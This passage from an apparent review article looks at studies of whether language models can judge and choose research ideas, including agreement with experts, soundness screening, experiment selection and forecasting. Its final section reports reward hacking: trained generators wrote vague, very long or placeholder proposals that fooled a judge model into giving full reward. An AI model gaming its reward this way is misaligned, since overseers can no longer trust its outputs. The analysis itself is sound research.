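The evolved programs did notably better than hand-written measures at rediscovering concepts in elementary number theory and in finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). A mathematician can also read one of these programs and object to a particular line.

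The reward, however, equates interesting mathematics with the concepts already on the list. A program earns nothing for leading the system to a new concept, whether or not mathematicians would value it. The hope is that features shared by primes, divisors and other familiar concepts will also identify unfamiliar ones worth studying. To test that, mathematicians would have to assess concepts that aren't on the list.

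## How far models' choices agree with those of human researchers

Citations, journal tiers and lists of familiar concepts record what a field has valued. Several studies from 2026 compare models with researchers more directly, by looking at which of two proposals each prefers, which step each would take next in a project, and which ideas each writes up. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers agree with each other, and researchers often disagree about untested ideas.

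### Finding cases that researchers agree on

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Much AI safety research has no measure of success that a program could calculate, so they used the researchers' preferences as the standard. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have motivated 93 proposals pitched to a fellowship at Anthropic. The model then wrote new proposals to answer these and similar questions. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

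Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. The table shows how often they agreed:

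| Confidence | Before discussion (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

The researchers' initial preferences hardly agreed more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, and discussion alone didn't increase agreement. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that a researcher still felt strongly about after discussing them. That figure is based on about 60 comparisons, and some of the difference between it and the other figures may be due to chance.

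Recordings of the discussions help to explain the disagreements. In 17 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, both of which can persist even between careful people.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher's revised scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. This is an estimate because many pairs combine proposals on different questions, and when no second researcher had scored both, as was often the case, the two scores came from different people. On the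 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

The 77 per cent therefore applies to clear cases, chosen because somebody felt strongly about them, and not to how often safety researchers agree in general. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the test partly measures whether a model shares that person's taste.

### How models did on the clear cases

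Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from about 41 to 60 per cent. Claude Fable 5 did best, and all the others were within the range expected from guessing. A guesser would reach 60 per cent on 92 pairs about one time in 30, so there is a fair chance that at least one of 19 guessers would. Fable 5's score also rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it was allowed more reasoning, which is better evidence that it has some skill. The score rose by the same amount when the model scored each proposal separately.

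Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60 per cent implies that it got only about a quarter right on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. That is worse than guessing. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet the models' explanations suggest that they based their choice on the question in 42 per cent of cases for these 18 pairs, compared with 5 per cent for the others. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from the models not following instructions, which may be easier to correct than poor judgement of research.

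The way the proposals were selected may also have lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and its own ratings helped narrow them to three. This probably removed many proposals that a model could have recognised as weak. A model might do better on the unfiltered output of an idea generator, where some proposals are plainly bad.

### Comparing judges with more experts

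In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models and several research agents the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references, and asked for a new research idea. Then 105 computer-science researchers, without knowing which system had written each idea, made over 6,000 comparisons between pairs of ideas on overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity.

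Fourteen language models judged the same pairs and agreed with the experts on overall quality 59.5 to 72.6 per cent of the time, and less often on feasibility (54.9 to 64.6 per cent). Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. But two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8 per cent of the time, so the models seem better than people at matching an expert's judgement of quality.

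A short calculation shows that the two figures can't be on the same scale. Ignoring ties, suppose each expert has a chance q of choosing the idea that most experts would prefer. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This equals 0.568 when q is about 0.68. Even a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would therefore match an individual expert only about 68 per cent of the time, yet the best model scored 72.6 per cent. This is probably because the experts' figure covers only part of the data and ties count as half in both scores. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests more consensus than the 56.8 per cent figure does.

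The experts may also have judged a proposal's completeness as much as its idea. The systems' ratings on the five criteria were almost perfectly correlated, and overall quality correlated especially closely with specificity. The low-ranked ideas that Chen and colleagues examined were often short and vague.

Some smaller studies are more favourable to automated judges. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56. The three best language-model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and the paper calls the judges a reasonable proxy. However, an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier to agree with. A third expert who agreed with each of the other two as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, slightly higher than any of the judges' correlations.

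*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that its judge agreed with the majority of five people on 8 of 10 pairs. Random guessing would match the majority on at least 8 pairs about one time in 18. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), excluding ties, two judges agreed with people 77 per cent of the time on likely impact and 72 per cent on originality. Each pair consisted of a model's idea and a reference idea, which can inflate agreement. For example, if the people and the judge each chose the reference 80 per cent of the time, they would agree on 68 per cent of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated.

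### Approving unsound plans

A system that screens ideas one at a time can approve them all, as The AI Scientist's novelty check nearly did, unlike a judge that compares ideas in pairs. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR. They removed the results and had 12 models decide whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They took the correct answers from the conference reviewers' soundness scores and left out papers on which the reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores.

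With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8 per cent of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0 per cent of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved 36.2 per cent of the sound proposals and 19.9 per cent of the unsound ones.

Suppose an AI-scientist pipeline produces 100 proposals, of which 40 are sound. The ordinary prompt would approve about 37 sound and 44 unsound proposals, and the strict prompt about 14 sound and 12 unsound. The share of approved proposals that are sound rises only from about 45 to 55 per cent, while the pipeline loses more than half of the sound proposals it would have kept. On average, the strict prompt made the models approve fewer proposals without making them much better at distinguishing sound from unsound ones. The effect varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 improving under the strict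 prompt and GPT-5.4 rejecting every proposal.

The conference reviewers had seen the finished papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their scores for soundness. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't show how well people would do at the same task.

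Models can recognise serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. The errors that models miss are probably subtler.

### Choosing a project's next step

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, studied the choice of what to pursue next, which researchers face at the end of most projects. They took 19 recent machine-learning papers and summarised each one's goal, hypotheses and results. A model then had to choose between two directions for the project. One was recommended as future work in the paper itself, and the other came from the future work of a similar paper. A language model had checked that the second direction was plausible and different from the first.

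Each model made 80 such choices twice, once with the options in each order. It could choose the author's direction both times, choose the alternative both times, or change its answer with the order. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of all answers that favoured the author's direction, including half of the answers from pairs that changed with the order.

| Model | Author both times (%) | Alternative both times (%) | Changed with order (%) | All answers favouring the author (%) |
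|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 23.8 | 13.8 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5 | 30.0 | 12.5 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 18.8 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 28.7 | 64 |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 36.2 | 13.8 | 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 55 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50 |

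In a small pilot, ten people answered some of the same questions and chose the author's direction in 61.1 per cent of 95 choices. Each person saw the options in only one order, so this figure should be compared with the last column, where six of the eight models chose the author's direction more often than the people did. This doesn't show that the models have better taste, because the people answered questions about only 23 of the 80 pairs, and six of the ten had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification.

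The author's direction was closer in meaning to the project's description in 64 of the 80 pairs, so always choosing the closer option would score 80 per cent, higher than any model. Agreement with the author may therefore partly measure how well a model can identify the option that fits the project, and a direction can fit well without being worth pursuing.

The models tended to disagree with authors on the same pairs. In 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models firmly preferred the alternative to the authors' choice. About 11 such pairs would be expected if the models had disagreed independently at their average rate. The models often chose to test whether a method worked more widely, while its authors chose to apply it.

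One of the papers described the idea generator by Si, Yang and colleagues, which settled on a few simple ideas. The paper recommended next improving the program that carries out the ideas, so that it could handle complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to work on the training objective, arguing that most ideas already ran successfully and that training had failed to improve the best ones. Both choices are reasonable given the results.

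Trehan and Chopra describe their scores as alignment with authors, not accuracy. To test whether the models understood the authors' preferences but disagreed with them, they asked seven of the models to predict what the authors would choose. In the cases where the models had firmly disagreed with the author, they kept to their original direction 73 per cent of the time and switched firmly to the author's only 7 per cent of the time. This suggests that in most of the disagreements, the models did not know what the authors wanted.

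### Comparing proposals with the papers that followed

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole collections of ideas instead of pairs. The study gave language-model agents the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, then compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with the papers that researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

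*Citation matching* measures whether proposals and papers draw on the same earlier work. For any two documents, it divides the number of sources they share by the number of different sources they cite between them. If a proposal cites 20 sources, a paper cites 30 and they share 5, the similarity is 5/45, or 0.11. Let J_A→H be the average similarity between each proposal and the paper closest to it, and J_H→A the average between each paper and the proposal closest to it. The score is

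$$M_{\text{cite}} = \frac{2\, J_{A \to H}\, J_{H \to A}}{J_{A \to H} + J_{H \to A}}$$

This is high only if both averages are high. A thousand versions of one popular idea could score well on the first average but would resemble few of the papers.

*Idea matching* breaks each document into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language-model judge then checks whether each part of a 2026 paper appears in the most similar proposals. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches count for more. Among human papers on machine-learning systems, 28 per cent match another on the problem (a weight of 1.8) and 4 per cent on the approach (a weight of 4.6).

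Zhong and colleagues also compared the human papers with each other to measure how much researchers agree among themselves. On average, the models reached about 26 per cent of that level of agreement for citations and 18 per cent for ideas. The human level for ideas was only 11 to 14 per cent, because researchers' approaches differ so much.

Some of the gap arises because most collections had 300 proposals, while the areas had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. But when Zhong and colleagues made some collections as large as the literature, matching levelled off well below the human level. Having seen the 2026 papers in training didn't seem to help, since the two models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than the four newer ones.

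Two more measures describe variety. *Citation diversity* multiplies the proposals' citation count, relative to a typical paper's, by the share of their citations that go to different sources. If proposals have half as many citations as a typical paper, and three-quarters of those citations go to different sources, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. *Idea diversity* is the weighted share of a proposal's parts that don't appear in any similar proposal in the collection.

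Agents with assigned topics often had more diverse citations than the human papers, but this measure tends to fall as a collection grows, so only collections of equal size can be compared fairly. None of the agents' collections reached the human papers' level of idea diversity, 84 to 88 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents scored 13 to 19 per cent when they chose their own topics, and at least 52 per cent when they were assigned topics and could read each other's earlier proposals.

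Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have less trouble finding the directions a community works on than turning them into concrete approaches. Their score isn't the best evidence for this, because approach and plan make up nearly three-quarters of its weight in machine-learning systems. Their results also show a serious problem with choosing directions. In automated research, they compared the 1,136 human papers with as many proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The papers covered 200 kinds of task, while the proposals covered only 36 when the model chose freely. The proposals covered 125 when the program assigned topics according to how common they were in the literature, so the model could write about many directions that it didn't choose by itself.

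### When a model disagrees

A proposal that resembles no human paper could be a poor idea, or a good one that researchers have overlooked. Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match on the other side. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores were:

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
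|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a match | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Reviewers gave the unmatched proposals the lowest scores, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that these were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. The result supports caution about ideas chosen only by a model. But the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by just over one point, with 48 proposals in each group, so most of the evidence comes from the scores for feasibility and expected success.

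Those scores are predictions by people from the same research community. If the community has a blind spot, its reviewers probably share it. The reviewers also identified 86 per cent of the proposals as written by AI, so hiding the source didn't work well, and any prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the scores. The papers also had an advantage because researchers tend to drop projects that fail and revise their plans as they learn what works, and none of the proposals had been through that process.

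Comparing the models suggests that agreement is an even poorer guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest model rating, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. We would expect the opposite if matching measured taste, though the review included only about 16 proposals from each model. Generic proposals may match more often because they could describe many papers.

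A model's failure to predict a particular paper is weak evidence of poor taste, because a field has many good ideas that nobody publishes that year. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured how much help models needed to arrive at the ideas in 87 recent papers. A model asked multiple-choice questions and gave each possible answer a probability p. A second model that knew the paper then chose the answer, which counted as −log₂ p bits of help. For example, an answer given a one-in-eight chance counted as 3 bits. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of about 70 bits, equivalent to being told the answers to 70 questions that each had two equally likely options. The researchers warn that a model needing this much help could still produce good ideas of its own.

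Average ratings also can't show whether a few of the unmatched proposals were excellent. One unmatched proposal, from Claude Haiku 4.5, suggested adding a topic model to a world model so that recurring situations would show up as distinct themes. A reviewer gave it 75 overall and took it for a human paper, but gave it only 40 for expected success. Only running the experiment could settle that doubt. A system that looks for overlooked directions needs to find the few that would work.

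## How chosen ideas fare when the experiments are run

A Stanford University group had experts rate research ideas, then had other researchers carry out some of them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first stage, which compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural-language processing with ideas from a language model. The model's ideas came from the generator that Gupta and Pruthi later tested for plagiarism.

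### Ratings on paper

All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, so that someone could test them within three months on ordinary hardware. For each human idea, the generator supplied one on the same topic, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 4,000 candidates per topic and rank them in a tournament.

To hide the source, a language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and Si checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, experts could tell the two kinds apart only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Si also picked a third group of ideas by hand from the generator's output. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, from 1 to 10, were:

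| | Human ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead on novelty was statistically significant in all three of the group's main tests. Its other leads were less certain, and the differences in feasibility could easily be chance. The ideas that Si picked scored slightly higher on every measure than those the model ranked highest, and only 17 of the 49 ideas were in both groups. This suggests a person chose a little better than the model from the same pool.

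The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The best language-model judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3 per cent of the time.

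### The advantage disappears

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the second stage, in which 43 recruited researchers each carried out one idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without knowing its source. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers, who also didn't know the sources, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

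The table compares the scores of these 43 ideas before and after the experiments:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but these differences weren't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. The model's ideas did drop significantly more than the human ideas on every measure.

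Some of that loss may come from which ideas happened to enter the second stage. Before the experiments, the model's ideas led on expected effectiveness by 1.17 points among the 43 ideas in that stage, but by only 0.4 to 0.5 among all the ideas in the first stage. The 24 model ideas had probably received some lucky ratings and the 19 human ideas some unlucky ones, and fresh reviews would tend to correct both. Starting from the smaller lead, the model's ideas would have lost about 1.1 points relative to the human ones, instead of 1.8. The choice of ideas can't explain the drop in novelty, because the model's lead there was similar in both sets.

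Si and colleagues considered whether the researchers had made the model's ideas worse by changing them. The researchers made about three changes per project, both for the model's ideas and for the human ones. The model often proposed recruiting native speakers or experts to judge results, and in six projects the researchers replaced these people with an automatic judge to save money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions. Reviewers also found that the two groups of projects followed the original ideas about equally closely and had code of equal quality.

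Their main explanation is that the two sets of reviewers judged different things. Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Nearly all the reviewers who saw experimental results considered how well the method had performed, and many noticed weak comparisons or high computing costs. When reviewers saw only proposals, the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

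An idea's rating on paper was usually a poor predictor of its rating after the experiments. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting afterward. For a system that chooses which ideas to pursue, this matters even more than the averages, because a judge that perfectly predicted the experts' first ratings would still have been a poor guide.

These results cover only prompting methods and one model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations behind. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. However, reviewers in the 2026 comparison by Zhong and colleagues still rated models' proposals well below human papers on expected success, but only 4 points out of 100 lower on presentation.

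### Running every proposal

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested six current models in October 2026. It separately measured how well they proposed good experiments, predicted the results, and picked the best of their own proposals. A researcher can be good at some of these and bad at others. For example, someone might think of five excellent experiments and know which to run first, but expect the wrong result from each.

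Each model received seven recent papers on language processing, one at a time, with their code. The papers had appeared in August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for a model to find and repeat. The procedure for each paper was:

1. The model reads the paper, searches the literature and proposes five small experiments. For each one, it states a hypothesis and a threshold that the main result should pass.
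2. It gives the probability that each result will pass its threshold, and ranks the five experiments by how worthwhile they are to pursue.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol writes the code for every experiment and runs it on one graphics processor for up to 45 minutes.
4. Three language models audit the results without knowing which model proposed the experiment.

Unlike in Co-Scientist's drug tests, the lowest-ranked experiments ran too, so Kanke could check whether the rankings were any good.

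Each model worked once alone and once as a team of four copies, in which two proposed experiments, one criticised the proposals and one made the final choice. One attempt ended in a refusal, and the rest produced 83 sets of five experiments. Of these 415 experiments, 412 produced a result.

An experiment counted as sound if most of the auditors found that it had followed its plan and produced valid evidence. It counted as valuable if their middle rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and as new if neither of two other model judges found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 met all three conditions. Adding the results from single models and teams gives these totals:

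| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and non-obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 415 | 194 | 126 |

The last column counts experiments that extended the paper or opened a new direction, and that few researchers in the field would have thought of, according to at least two of three model reviewers. Only 73 of the 194 are in both of the last two columns. Most of the others were sensible but expected. Of all the experiments, 44 per cent matched a list of obvious follow-ups that the models had written after reading only the paper. For one paper, on generating text faster, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the paper's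 appendix.

The less obvious experiments were at least as likely to be worthwhile. Of the 126 in the last column, 58 per cent were sound, valuable and new, compared with 42 per cent of the others. However, the reviewers recommended larger follow-up studies more often for experiments from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which stayed closer to the paper.

Working in teams produced 0.71 more good experiments per set of five, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also raised the cost of each set from $15 to about $24.

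### Predicting the results

Kanke measured the models' forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the result passes its threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

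The score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of passing is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The first term is zero when the forecaster gives the true probability. Even then, the second term remains, and it is smallest when the result is nearly certain either way.

The agents' forecasts were modestly better than a simple base rate that gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers. Their average error score was 0.192, about a fifth lower than the base rate's 0.240.

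Comparing the models is harder because they set themselves different tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the cautious end of a margin of error to pass the threshold, while the others mostly used the measured value itself. The last column below shows the score that each model would have got by always forecasting its own pass rate, had it known that rate in advance:

| Model | Results that passed | Brier score | Score from always forecasting that rate |
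|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Astra scored best, but part of its advantage came from setting strict tests that usually failed, and the outcomes of such tests are easier to forecast. Luna would have scored better if it had given the same answer every time.

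Kanke also gave the paper and the five plans to a fresh copy of each model, without the agent's notes, code or literature search. These copies forecast about as well as the agents did, with a difference in Brier score of 0.006, which chance could explain. The agents' extra reading may have been of little use for forecasting, or the agents may have put everything useful into the plans, which had to be complete enough for another model to carry out. Averaging the forecasts of all six models' fresh copies gave a slightly better score of 0.179.

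An experiment can miss its threshold and still be informative. In four attempts on one paper, the agents tested whether a model's own errors harmed its output more than random errors of the same size. They set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points in three attempts, which passed, and at 8 points in the fourth, which failed. The reviewers took all four results as support for the hypothesis. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

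### Picking the best of five

After the experiments, the auditors ranked each set of five by research value. The agent's first choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38 per cent of sets, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because taking the experiment that the agent had written first did almost as well. The agent's advantage over this rule was 3 percentage points, with a margin of error from −8 to 15, so the study neither shows nor rules out a useful advantage. The first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

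The agents seem to have ranked experiments largely in the order they wrote them. In 47 per cent of sets, their first choice was the experiment they had written first, compared with the 20 per cent expected if order didn't matter. They also tended to write the obvious experiments first. In 61 per cent of sets, the first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35 per cent for the fifth.

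The agents' first choices also passed the threshold more often than their last choices (47 per cent against 29 per cent). Favouring likely successes is reasonable for a researcher who needs a result soon, but a researcher who does so would tend to miss uncertain experiments that could teach more. The auditors also ranked experiments higher when the result had passed, mostly because the evidence was clearer, so some of the 38 per cent may reflect a preference they shared with the agents.

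The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their proposals, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

### Models judging models

Language models produced every label in the study, including those for soundness, value, novelty and obviousness. Two of the three auditors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the six models under test and wrote the code for the experiments. No person checked whether the 194 experiments were worth running, and the study had no human proposals for comparison.

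Kanke tested the auditors by planting one error in a copy of each of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the errors and raised no false alarms on the originals. This is some reassurance about soundness, but the test did not measure whether the auditors can recognise valuable research.

The judgements of novelty were less stable. Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 of the 415 experiments, while GPT-6.1 Sol found it for 117. The figure of 194 uses the stricter combination of the two, and would have been higher using Opus 5.5 alone. Each model attempted each paper only once in each arrangement, so nobody knows how much the results would change on a second attempt.

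### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts and scored them by results instead of opinions. People set the problem, and the model chose a series of experiments to solve it, using each result to decide what to try next. The eight problems were in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

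To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, the model under test only described what to do, and a fixed copy of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four experts used the same copy of Claude and had the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

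The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert used 20 hours of processor time and the model used 10, the multiplier is 2. When two attempts end with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). It was therefore more efficient than the best experts on these problems, and an attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of processor time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

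The problems suited this kind of search because every attempt received a quick and reliable score, whereas most research questions come without one. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems the drop could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

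A language model also classified 540 of the models' final solutions by how much they departed from published methods. Most combined or tuned known techniques, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so these problems may not have required inventing anything new.

In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same attempt, so missing by 1 point when scores typically changed by 2 counted as an error of 0.5. Forecasting no change from the last experiment gave an average error of 0.61, while random variation between repeated runs made an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. Models have reached roughly 0.4, about halfway between the two.

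Experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily build on a lucky result.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. When they put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how fast AI research would speed up as AI does more of it, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the calculation assumes that models are getting better at choosing problems as quickly as they are at choosing experiments.

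## What happens when the judge is optimised against or widely shared

Researchers have mostly tested these judges on ideas that weren't written to score well. In practice, a system may pick the highest-scoring of thousands of ideas or train its generator on the scores, so the judge has to be accurate on ideas selected or generated for their high scores. If many research groups adopt the same judge, their individually reasonable choices can also narrow the range of problems the field pursues.

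### How choosing by score favours errors

In *OMNI*, Zhang and colleagues predicted that a model of interestingness might stop being a good indicator of what is interesting if someone fine-tuned a task generator to produce tasks the model favours. They described this as a case of Goodhart's law.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose each idea has a true worth W, and the judge's score is S = W + ε, where ε is the judge's error. Worth and error each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither depends on the other. This judge would pick the better of two random ideas 75 per cent of the time, about as often as the best judge that Wen and colleagues trained. A high score can come from high worth or from a lucky error, so the average worth of ideas with score s is

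$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

Now suppose that one idea in 1,000 also has some feature that fools the judge into giving it a 10, although its worth is 0. The table shows what happens when a system picks the highest-scoring idea from larger and larger pools:

| Ideas in the pool | Winner's score, no trick ideas | Winner's worth, no trick ideas | Chance that a trick idea wins | Winner's worth, with trick ideas |
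|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

As the pool of ideas grows, ordinary errors make the score increasingly overstate the winner's worth, but the winner still gets better. With trick ideas, the winner improves at first and then becomes worthless. A test on 100 ideas would probably contain no trick ideas, so the judge could pass it easily. Training a generator on the scores makes matters worse, because once the generator finds the trick, the reward teaches it to repeat the trick.

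### Generators that learned to please a judge

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) report tricks of this kind in *Debate as Reward*. They trained a language model to propose methods for answering research questions drawn from published papers. A judge model rewarded each proposal that matched the paper's abstract. The trained model learned to write very long ideas, or vague and generic ones. In one case, it wrote only a placeholder, "... the answer part ...". Because the judge was given the question and the abstract, it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this matched the abstract, and gave the full reward.

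*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with the correct answers to school mathematics problems. The judge had no answer key. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at 20 per cent.

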